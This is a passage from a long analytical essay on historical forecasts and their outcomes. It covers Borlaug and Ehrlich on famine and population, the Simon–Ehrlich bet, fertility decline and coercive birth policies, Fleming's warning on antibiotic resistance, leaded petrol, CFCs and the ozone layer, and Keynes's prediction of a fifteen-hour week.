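| 2010s | about half a million | Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen |

The worst famine of the period was therefore over before either book appeared. It followed Mao Zedong's forced collectivisation of farming, and outsiders knew little about it. Wars or governments also caused most of the later famines. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the years just before and after. Labourers starved because they had lost their wages and could not buy food. Better seeds could do little about lost wages, so relief, trade and politics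 share the credit with Borlaug for the falling numbers.

In 1970 Borlaug said the new crops had won only "a breathing space". He thought they could provide enough food for three decades if governments made full use of them, but people also had to have fewer children, "otherwise the success of the green revolution will be ephemeral only". He calculated that population growth of 2% a year would bring the world to 6.5 billion people by 2000.

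The actual number was about 6.2 billion, nearly as many people as Borlaug had feared, and farmers fed them with food to spare. AgBioWorld notes that food production outgrew population everywhere except sub-Saharan Africa. Borlaug called for a second Green Revolution in that region on his ninetieth birthday in 2004. The breathing space has lasted well beyond the expected three decades, although about 670 million people were still undernourished in 2024. Borlaug had also trusted people to slow population growth within twenty years. He was largely right, as the worldwide average fell from nearly five births per woman in 1970 to a little over three in 1990, but Borlaug (2001) still warned of a "population monster".

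Ehrlich conceded less than one might expect after Borlaug's successes. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that the book's message was "even more important today than it was forty years ago". An encyclopaedia article, *The Population Bomb*, reports that Ehrlich put deaths from hunger since 1968 at 200 to 300 million. That total resembles his original forecast but covers forty years instead of ten, averaging five to seven million deaths a year. When he wrote the book, he already thought that at least 3.5 million people were dying of hunger annually, and he quoted a magazine's estimate of five million for Indian children alone. Chronic hunger on that scale is terrible, but it is not the surge he predicted. The world's death rate, which he had said must rise substantially, fell from 13 per thousand people in 1965–74 to 10 in the late 1980s.

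His longer-term argument is harder to dismiss. Ehrlich and Harte (2015) observe that civilisation has never had lasting food security, and fifty good years do not prove that food supplies will be secure for the next fifty.

### The wager

John Harte, Ehrlich's co-author there, had also joined him in losing his most famous bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become scarcer. Ehrlich, Harte and the physicist John Holdren chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. Simon would pay them any rise in the basket's total price over ten years, after inflation, and they would pay him any fall. The world gained more than 800 million people over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

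The cheque is weak evidence that Simon understood the world better than Ehrlich, though people still cite it as proof. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six in ten. Metals were expensive in 1980, after a decade of oil shocks and inflation, which made it a bad year to bet on a further rise. A win for Ehrlich would also have proved little, because prices over ten years depend heavily on booms, recessions and cartels. The bet covered only metals, so it did not test the forecasts of famine.

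### Why women had fewer children

The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reported in 2008 that births had fallen from 6 per mother in 1972 to about 2.9, though these figures fit developing countries better than the whole world. Ehrlich credited education, jobs for women, contraceptives and the rising cost of large families. Demographers would add child survival. How much each contributed is disputed, because these changes usually happened together.

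Most couples limit births with contraception, but its availability does not necessarily explain why they want fewer children. France had small families in the nineteenth century, long before the pill. Lant Pritchett found in 1994 that differences in how many children women wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries, which leaves little for the supply of contraceptives to explain. His critics reply that family planning programmes also change what women want. The best test took place in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, where health workers brought contraceptives to women's homes in some villages but not in others. By 1996 fertility had fallen a long way in both groups of villages and was about 15% lower in the visited ones.

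Schooling seems to matter more. Using a century of data from some seventy countries, Fabrice Murtin found that an increase in primary schooling from zero to six years was associated with a 40 to 80% fall in fertility. The wide range suggests that the evidence is imprecise. In Nigeria, Una Osili and Bridget Long estimated that each extra year of school reduced births before age 25 by about 0.25 per woman.

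Better child survival has a fairly small direct effect on birth rates. A couple who want three surviving children need about four births if a quarter of children die and just over three if 3% do, a difference of less than one birth. Parents who no longer fear losing children may also decide to have fewer and spend more on each. Small families usually accompany higher incomes but do not require them. In Bangladesh, births per woman fell from nearly seven to little more than two while the country was still poor.

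### What people did because of the forecast

An Indian minister suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to carry out the plan and sent helicopters, vehicles and surgeons to help. He wrote that this was perhaps coercion, "but coercion in a good cause."

India tried something close to this in 1976, after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had suspended civil liberties. To meet sterilisation quotas, some officials withheld teachers' salaries or families' ration cards until a man had a vasectomy, and police rounded up other men. Surgeons sterilised 8.3 million people in a year, and an official inquiry later counted 1,774 deaths. Voters voted Gandhi out in March 1977, and vasectomy has never regained its popularity. India's fertility kept falling gradually without such methods and is now about two births per woman. Ehrlich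 can't be blamed for what Gandhi's officials did, since India had its own family planners and its own fears. But foreign lenders and governments had urged India to act faster, and few of them protested against the coercion.

China's campaign lasted much longer. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, the missile scientist Song Jian borrowed methods from the circle around *The Limits to Growth* and projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. The government began restricting most urban couples to one child around 1980. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Because many parents wanted a son, the policy also left China with tens of millions more men than women.

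Chinese officials have claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang argued in 2013 that this figure comes from projecting the birth rates of the 1950s and 1960s forward. But fertility had already fallen from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to under three by 1979, before the policy began. Daniel Goodkind defended a number of that size in 2017, estimating that China had 360 to 520 million fewer people because of its birth restrictions. He included the restrictions of the 1970s, when officials were already pressing couples to marry late and stop having children early.

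Part of the dispute is thus about which policy to count, and the rest is about what Chinese parents would have done if left alone. Thailand gives some idea, since fertility there fell from over five children per woman to below two in about a generation, with free contraceptives and cheerful publicity. The one-child rule probably prevented far fewer births than its defenders claim, and rising incomes and schooling might have prevented most of those a little later.

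### Too few births

In 2024, United Nations demographers projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. Their projection for 2100 was about 700 million lower than the one they had made a decade earlier. More than half of all countries already had fewer than the 2.1 births per woman needed to replace each generation.

Ehrlich used Costa Rica as an example of dangerous population growth. He noted that its population would double between 1966 and 1983 if the trend continued. It grew by about 60% over that period, and Costa Rican women now have about 1.2 children each. South Korea, which once campaigned against large families, recorded 0.72 births per woman in 2023 and 0.75 in 2024. China ended its one-child rule in 2015, but its population has been shrinking since 2022. Births there fell to about 7.9 million in 2025, less than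 half the number in 2016.

Governments now pay people to have children, including some that once discouraged births. In 2025 China began giving parents 3,600 yuan a year, about $500, for each child under three. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion since 2006 on raising its birth rate, and Hungary exempts many mothers from income tax. Most studies find that such payments have modest effects, partly because some parents have children earlier but don't have more of them. Ehrlich thought low birth rates were a minor worry compared with overpopulation. He told the Monitor that he would like to see the world's population decline voluntarily to between 1.5 and 2 billion.

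At 0.75 births per woman, each Korean generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before. Like the 37-year doubling, this projection assumes that current rates will continue, and it should be treated with the same suspicion. In 1935 the statistician Enid Charles showed that if births and deaths kept falling as they had been, the population of England and Wales would shrink from 40 million to fewer than 5 million by 2035. A baby boom followed within a few years, and about 62 million people live there now.

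Technology may have helped cause that boom. Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Guillaume Vandenbroucke argued in 2005 that washing machines and other appliances made raising children less work. Martha Bailey and William Collins compared American counties and found little support for this explanation, since births did not rise more where electricity and appliances spread faster. The Amish, who used few such machines, also had a baby boom.

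Future inventions could raise birth rates or reduce the effects of low ones. Biologists have already bred mice from eggs made out of skin cells, and a safe human version would let women have children later in life. That would help people who want children but have run out of time, but not those who lack a partner or a home, or who don't want children. Machines could also do more of the work left by a shortage of young people, including caring for the old. Birth rates would stay low, but a shrinking workforce would matter less, which would count as overturning the problem under the definition used here.

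## New hazards from successful inventions, and who saw them coming

The population growth that alarmed Ehrlich came mainly from falling death rates, which fell partly because vaccines, insecticides and antibiotics had brought many infections under control. But antibiotics also led to resistant bacteria. Leaded petrol fixed a fault in car engines but spread a poison, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made refrigerators safe but thinned the ozone layer. People foresaw some of these hazards but not others. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, described resistance himself. A physiologist warned against leaded petrol in 1925, but a government committee overruled him. Nobody had grounds for a warning about CFCs until the early 1970s, some forty years after they went on sale.

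### Fleming's warning

In 1928 a stray mould killed the staphylococci around it on one of Fleming's culture plates in London. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) claimed credit only for not neglecting what he saw. A test on human blood convinced him that the mould might be useful. Phenol, a standard antiseptic, destroyed white blood cells at strengths that left bacteria alive. Fluid from the mould stopped the bacteria without harming the white cells, even when he diluted it up to a thousand times. He could not purify the drug, but Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford concentrated it and published their first results in 1940. By 1945 American factories were growing the mould in large tanks.

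Near the end of the lecture, Fleming warned that patients might take too little penicillin. He said the drug was so harmless that doctors need not fear giving too much, but bacteria in the laboratory became resistant after doses too weak to kill them, and "the same thing has occasionally happened in the body". He imagined a Mr X, who buys penicillin in a shop for a sore throat and takes less than he needs. The streptococci that survive are resistant, and he passes them to his wife, who dies of a pneumonia that penicillin would once have cured. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough", and he blamed Mr X for her death.

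Bacteria become resistant through selection, although Fleming spoke of educating them. In a large population, a few may carry a gene that protects them from the drug. A dose that kills only the others leaves these few with the food and space to multiply. Many resistant staphylococci make penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks open a ring of atoms in the penicillin molecule. Penicillin needs this ring intact to stop bacteria from building their cell walls.

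Resistance to penicillin had already been reported when Fleming gave his lecture. In December 1940, two months before the Oxford team first treated a patient, Edward Abraham and Chain reported in Nature that a common gut bacterium made an enzyme that destroyed penicillin. In 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon described staphylococci that had become resistant in patients during treatment. Later accounts often wrongly put the warning first. ReAct's *the discovery of antibiotics* dates the first case of resistance to 1947. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), which gave Fleming's warning the highest rating of its new cases, puts the first documented resistance more than twenty years after the warning. The 1947 date may come from the bacteriologist Mary Barber, who found that the resistant share of staphylococci at a London hospital rose from 14% in 1946 to 38%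 in 1947 and 59% in 1948.

Fleming therefore predicted that resistance would spread, not that it would appear. He warned that this would happen if people could buy penicillin freely, and he was right about the danger but mostly wrong about how it would grow. Britain restricted penicillin to prescriptions in 1947, so Mr X could no longer have bought it there. Resistant staphylococci spread anyway, above all in hospitals, where doctors prescribed the doses. In the early 1950s American and British farmers began feeding small amounts of antibiotics to healthy pigs and chickens to fatten them faster. This was underdosing on a scale Fleming hadn't imagined. Around 1960 Japanese researchers showed that bacteria can pass resistance genes to other species of bacteria. Yet the streptococcus that causes most bacterial sore throats is one of the few common germs that penicillin still reliably kills.

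His moral also holds better for some infections than for others. Too little treatment breeds resistance in tuberculosis. But Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued in the BMJ in 2017 that for many infections a longer course does more harm, because it gives the normally harmless bacteria on a patient's skin and in the gut more time to become resistant. Those bacteria can cause infections later, or pass their resistance genes to others that do.

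An international team estimated in The Lancet in 2024 that bacterial resistance to antibiotics directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played a part in 4.71 million. The smaller figure is the number of deaths that would have been avoided if the drugs had worked against the same infections, and the larger is the number that would have been avoided if the patients had not had those infections. The team expected direct deaths to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050. A British government review had suggested in 2014 that deaths could reach 10 million a year by then, though it counted more diseases and assumed that resistance would rise steeply. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant to antibiotics.

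Most of the people counted in the smaller estimate would have been just as hard to save in 1928, when there were no antibiotics. Resistance has undone part of penicillin's benefit. The loss is serious, especially for surgery and cancer treatment, which rely on antibiotics to control infection, but penicillin has still saved far more people than resistance has killed.

### The expected end of infectious disease

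American doctors of the 1960s had good reason to turn from infections to other diseases. Infections killed 797 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 36 in 1980, according to a 1999 count by Gregory Armstrong and colleagues. About two-thirds of that fall had happened by 1937, before penicillin, thanks to cleaner water, better food and housing, and some vaccines. But the rate fell fastest from 1938 to 1952, by 8.2% a year, as penicillin and the slightly older sulphonamide drugs came into use. Infectious disease in rich countries only partly fits the definition of an overturned problem, because penicillin sped up a decline that was already well under way.

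In 1971 the epidemiologist Abdel Omran named this change the epidemiologic transition. He divided history into three ages. In the age of pestilence and famine, life expectancy was 20 to 40 years. In the age of receding pandemics, epidemics became rarer and life expectancy rose to about 50. In the third age, people mostly die of what he called degenerative and man-made diseases, such as heart disease and cancer. Omran thus expected technology to create some new causes of death. His scheme had no later age in which epidemics came back, but other writers have since added one.

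The virologist Macfarlane Burnet and the microbiologist David White made a more explicit forecast in 1972, in the fourth edition of *Natural History of Infectious Disease*. They wrote that the most likely future of infectious disease "will be very dull". People usually quote the line without its conditions. Burnet and White were forecasting for the 1970s and assumed that no big war or other catastrophe would intervene. They also allowed for a wholly unexpected new disease, though they thought none had appeared in the previous fifty years. That was already doubtful, because in 1967 the previously unknown Marburg virus had infected about thirty people in Germany and Yugoslavia and killed seven.

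William Stewart, the US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, is famous for announcing that it was time to close the book on infectious diseases and declare the war against pestilence won, but the remark is apocryphal. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* (Spellberg and Taylor-Blake, 2013) reports a search of newspapers, medical journals and the records of Congress that found no source for it. In the 1967 speech that people cite, Stewart said, "Warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field". In a 1968 speech at Johns Hopkins University, he argued that microbiology could no longer serve as the measure of public health, but added that infections would always require vigilance.

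Spellberg and Taylor-Blake trace the legend to a 1989 conference on new viruses in Washington, which Stewart did not attend. Speakers there used him as an example of complacency. One of the organisers later named as his source someone who had also only been told about the speech. The New York Times reported the point in mild terms. The same month, Newsday quoted Stewart as saying the famous words to Congress. In her best-selling 1994 book, the journalist who wrote the Newsday article changed the setting to a White House gathering and cited the speech with the warning flags.

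Spellberg and Taylor-Blake say that leading figures, including a Nobel laureate and a medical dean, did express this belief between 1948 and the mid-1980s. It also affected spending, if Business Week was right in 1991 that the budget of the US National Institutes of Health more than doubled between 1970 and 1975 while money for research on infections grew by only 20%. American prices rose by nearly 40% in those years, so funding for infection research fell in real terms. Stewart's own reason for shifting attention was sound. He pointed out in 1971 that doctors had reduced deaths from infection so far that further progress could hardly lower the overall death rate, and that chronic disease now killed more people.

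In June 1981 American health officials described five young men in Los Angeles with a rare pneumonia, the first published cases of AIDS. HIV, the virus that causes it, has since killed about 44 million people, according to the United Nations. The American death rate from infections rose from 36 per 100,000 in 1980 to 63 in 1995, before better drugs brought it down. COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019, and the World Health Organization attributes about 15 million deaths to the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, including people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed.

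Antibiotics don't act on viruses and did nothing to produce these two, so neither is a replacement problem. Both viruses contradict the idea that a rich country could stop worrying about new infections, but they did not bring back the conditions of 1900. COVID-19 killed about 125 of every 100,000 Americans in 2021, less than a sixth of the death rate from all infections in 1900.

### Lead in petrol

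Early car engines knocked. In a petrol engine the piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and a flame should spread smoothly across the cylinder. Under too much pressure, the last of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it, with a noise like a hammer. Engineers therefore had to keep the pressure low, which wasted fuel. In an ideal engine, the share of the heat that becomes work is

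*η* = 1 − *r*^(1 − *γ*)

Here *r* is the compression ratio, the cylinder's largest volume divided by its smallest, and *γ* is about 1.4 for air. Raising *r* from 4 to 8 raises *η* from about 43% to 56%, so the same petrol does nearly a third more work. Real engines are less efficient at both ratios, but they gain similarly from higher compression.

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found in December 1921 that less than a teaspoonful of tetraethyl lead per gallon of petrol stopped engine knock. His superior, Charles Kettering, wanted engines that used less fuel, partly because government geologists expected American oil to run short within a generation. Fear of running out of oil, like Jevons's earlier fear about coal, therefore helped to put lead into petrol. Alcohol also stopped knock, but it had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel, and nobody could patent it.

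People had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and warnings about leaded gasoline began before it first went on sale in February 1923. In October 1922, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service told his superiors that lead from exhausts might become a serious menace to health. Thomas Midgley, who developed the fuel, spent part of that winter recovering from lead poisoning.

In October 1924, five men died at a Standard Oil works in New Jersey that made the lead additive, and about 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations or fits. Newspapers called the product "loony gas". Workers had also died at plants in Ohio and elsewhere in New Jersey, bringing the total to more than a dozen. New York City banned leaded petrol. Midgley washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe. The federal Bureau of Mines then announced that animals had breathed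 exhaust from leaded petrol for months without harm. General Motors had paid for that study, and the bureau had agreed to let the manufacturer review its findings before publication.

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming invited the industry and its critics to a one-day conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. The manufacturers had stopped selling leaded petrol while they waited for the outcome. Kettering and Frank Howard, of the company that sold the additive, argued that the country needed it to save oil, and Howard called it an apparent gift of God. They treated the deaths as an industrial accident that better factories would prevent. Robert Kehoe, the company's medical adviser, said the company would give up the product if anybody showed that exhaust harmed the public, but that nobody should abandon something so useful over a fear without evidence.

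Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He worried less about the factory deaths than about the lead dust that millions of cars would scatter in the streets, where people would breathe it for years. A month earlier he had predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. By then, he added, many cars would be unable to run on anything else. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, said that a company might control lead inside a factory but not across a whole country.

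Cumming appointed a committee, which had about seven months. It examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, only some of whom used leaded petrol. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban, and sales resumed. The finding was weak because, as the committee noted in its report, those men had used leaded petrol for a couple of years at most, and longer experience and wider use might reveal diseases that develop more slowly. The committee asked the government to continue the research, but the government did not, and for about forty years industry paid for most American research on lead and health, much of it under Kehoe.

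Kehoe argued that the body takes in lead naturally, gets rid of it at about the same rate, and is unharmed below a fairly high threshold. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this view after studying a different problem, the age of the Earth. He had calculated it from lead in meteorites, which required an extremely clean laboratory because lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people naturally would. He wrote that Kehoe had shown the lead levels he measured were typical, but had wrongly assumed they were natural. Patterson and his colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's snow had increased several hundredfold since ancient times, rising steeply after about 1940. He lost research contracts after he spoke out.

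Lead was removed from American petrol partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers fitted from the 1975 model year to meet limits on other exhaust gases. New cars therefore needed unleaded fuel. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37%, closely in step with the amount of lead in petrol, which was hard to explain if most of the lead in their blood came from food and soil. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, though many small propeller aircraft still use leaded fuel.

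Henderson had been right about the exhaust, the delay and the cars that could run only on leaded petrol. The total damage is difficult to measure. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. They had no blood tests from most of the early decades, so they inferred childhood exposure from petrol sales. Some refiners replaced lead with the additive MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks and made drinking water in parts of the United States taste of turpentine.

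### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Midgley also developed the first CFC refrigerant. Household refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all toxic, and leaks of methyl chloride killed about ten people in Chicago at the end of the decade. Midgley and his colleagues looked for a nontoxic, nonflammable compound that boiled at the right temperature. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, a carbon atom with two chlorine and two fluorine atoms attached. In 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful of the gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foam and air conditioning.

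Nobody in 1930 knew enough to foresee what CFCs would do. Physicists knew that ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, forms a layer high in the atmosphere and absorbs ultraviolet light. The first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone appeared that year, but it involved only oxygen. Nobody could detect traces of CFCs in the air until the British scientist James Lovelock invented a sensitive enough instrument in the late 1950s. Lovelock found the gases even over the remote Atlantic in the early 1970s, and wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

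A cautious chemist might still have asked where such a stable gas would end up. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked this after hearing of Lovelock's measurements, and published their answer in June 1974. Rain does not wash CFCs out, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards for decades. Above most of the ozone layer, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃) and with single oxygen atoms:

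Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can destroy another ozone molecule. One atom may destroy some 100,000 of them before another reaction removes it from the cycle. The same stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen allowed them to reach the ozone layer.

The World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the danger to the ozone layer in 1975 (WMO, 2025). The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Concern then faded, partly because the forecasts became milder. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it forecast only 2 to 4%.

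In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. NASA's satellite software had flagged unusually low ozone readings as suspect, and the agency's scientists were already checking them when the British paper appeared. The popular story that the software had thrown away years of these readings is wrong.

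The models had left out the clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind around the continent, the polar vortex, holds the cold air in place.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before an airborne research team announced strong evidence that chlorine caused the ozone hole. At first the treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, but later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out. Every country has ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

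The treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, while the first American limits on lead in petrol came 48 years after Henderson's warning, although he had far more evidence in 1925 than anyone had about CFCs in 1930. Early knowledge of a hazard evidently does not ensure an early response. The response to CFCs was faster partly because only a couple of dozen companies made them, the largest of them expected to profit from substitutes, and the ozone hole was frightening in a way that a gradual rise in blood lead was not. It also mattered that researchers independent of the manufacturers made the measurements.

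The substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, but they trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of the most common one warms the planet about 1,500 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The main CFC in refrigerators had several times that effect, so the switch reduced warming at first. HFCs became a concern because the number of air conditioners was growing so fast, much as cleaner vehicles had stopped helping cities once there were enough of them.

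Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries agreed to reduce HFCs step by step. WMO expects this to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat says up to one degree, but its figure includes warming avoided through more efficient cooling equipment. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed HFC-23, an especially powerful greenhouse gas, because scientists measure more of it in the air than countries' reports can account for. They encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations. Some of the latest refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. Scientists are still studying its long-term effects.

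The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and the size of the ozone hole in a single year is little evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually large polar vortex. Ozone researcher Paul Newman, quoted by NOAA, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

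According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports more recent research in which space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) also gives the 2070s. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. It will also cover how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone, so this time scientists are examining a side effect before anyone has used the technology on a large scale.

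### Late lessons and false alarms

The EU's European Environment Agency (EEA) collected cases like these in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The first volume (2001) has 14 case studies, including CFCs, asbestos, antibiotics in animal feed and the petrol additive MTBE. The second (2013) adds 20 more, including leaded petrol. In most of them, somebody had published credible evidence of harm years or decades before governments acted. The EEA concluded that governments should act on weaker evidence than they usually require, especially when harm would be widespread and hard to reverse, and should keep monitoring technologies after approving them.

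Critics replied that acting on weak evidence would lead governments to restrict many harmless things, and they gave examples. In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested those examples. They searched the literature and asked experts for cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and found 88. They then checked each case against the scientific record, counting it as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected hazard that later evidence showed to be harmless or very minor.

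Only four of the 88 cases passed: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, rules on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Many of the other 84 turned out to be real risks. In some, scientists were still arguing about the evidence, and in others governments had never acted on the alarm.

The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can hurt people. About 45 million Americans were vaccinated against an epidemic that never came, and some 450 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine probably caused most of those cases. This harm was small compared with that of leaded petrol, and the EEA argues that missed hazards have usually done far more harm than false alarms.

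Four of the 88 alleged false alarms proved to be false, which counts against the critics who supplied the examples but does not mean that 95% of all alarms are justified. Hansen and Tickner examined only alleged false alarms, and their definition excludes warnings that governments ignored and that came to nothing. Those are probably the most common kind of false alarm, and few people have a reason to write about them.

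The case studies have the opposite bias. Their editors knew how each story had ended and chose hazards that had proved real. A historian can nearly always find someone who warned of a confirmed hazard, because most new technologies draw objections of some kind. Mitchell, South Dakota, for example, banned cars. The 34 case studies would justify acting on early warnings if governments had received 50 such warnings in the period, but would be much weaker support if they had received 5,000. Henderson's argument was good even on the evidence of 1925, since lead was a known poison and nobody had tested long exposure. To judge warnings in general, researchers would have to list all those published in a given year and follow each one up. No such study of technological hazards seems to exist.

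## Upheavals that were forecast and did not come

Forecasters sometimes expect too little change, as when Burnet and White thought infectious disease would become dull and Kehoe saw no reason to fear leaded petrol. But well-informed people have also predicted upheavals that never came, including an age of leisure, mass unemployment caused by computers, and electricity too cheap to meter.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

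The economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) early in the Depression, when many people in Britain thought progress was over. He set the slump aside and asked how people would live in a hundred years.

Keynes began with compound growth. He wrote that Queen Elizabeth I had invested about £40,000 of the treasure Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580, and that at 3¼% a year this would have grown to £4 billion, the total of Britain's foreign investments. (Exactly 3¼% gives about £2.9 billion, while 3.35% gives about £4 billion.) He supposed that capital would grow by 2% a year and technical efficiency by more than 1%, and predicted that people in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times richer by 2030. That requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1% a year.

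Income per head is now roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and six times in the United States, so this part of Keynes's forecast was good, even though his conditions were not met. He had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but the Second World War began in 1939 and the world's population has quadrupled since 1930.

His next premise was that people's wants could be satisfied. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people satisfy only by feeling superior to others. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable but thought people would soon meet their absolute needs and turn to other things. This has not happened. The economy and the cost of living were still among the most common answers Americans gave Gallup at the end of 2025, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs,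 but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) lists high living costs as one reason Republicans lost the midterm elections of November 2026. Absolute needs have also grown to include treatments that people could not get in 1930, such as hip replacements.

Keynes predicted that the amount of work would shrink, and he suggested his famous fifteen-hour week as a way to share out what was left. He thought most people would be unhappy with nothing to do, but that three hours of work a day would be enough to content them. He expected that farming, mining and manufacturing would soon need only a quarter of the usual effort. In the United States, these industries employed about half of workers in 1930 and now employ about a tenth, while producing far more. But most of the people they no longer needed took jobs in services.

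Full-time workers in Britain and the United States worked about 2,300 hours in 1929, or nearly 45 a week, according to the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns. The average American worker now works about 1,800 hours a year and the average German about 1,350. A fifteen-hour week would come to 780 hours a year. Some of the extra leisure has come from longer schooling and longer retirement, but many more women now have paid jobs. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis estimated in 2009 that Americans had about as much leisure per head in 2005 as in 1900. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, who classified activities differently, found that leisure had grown by several hours a week since 1965.

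Economists have offered many reasons why hours fell so little, and *Revisiting Keynes*, edited by Pecchi and Piga, collects replies to Keynes's essay. One reason is that higher wages make free time more expensive. Someone who earns five times as much can better afford an afternoon off but also gives up five times as much pay for it, and Keynes largely ignored the second effect. Another reason is what Keynes himself described as relative needs, which depend on what other people have. If families compete for houses near good schools, a family that cuts its hours while others don't will lose out.

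Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. Inequality may explain why low-paid people can't afford to work less, but not why well-paid Americans now tend to work longer hours than low-paid ones. Keynes, by contrast, saw the idle rich of his day as an early example of how everyone would live. Germans work fewer hours than Americans with much the same machines, which suggests that technology alone does not determine working hours. Germans have stronger unions, longer holidays and higher taxes on extra earnings, though economists disagree about how much each of these matters.

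Keynes concluded that the struggle for subsistence would give way to humanity's "permanent problem" of how to live well with so much freedom. He feared that the new leisure would cause something like a general nervous breakdown. That leisure never arrived, so his fear remains untested.

### Wiener and the factory without employees

Keynes also warned of "technological unemployment", which occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He considered it temporary, but Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected a disaster. In his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he told the head of the American car workers' union that a cheap, fast computer could run an assembly line. The computer would receive numerical readings from thermometers, photocells and other instruments, its output would turn shafts, and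 more sensors would check the shafts. Engineers could adapt it to almost any industry by changing the tape that held its instructions.

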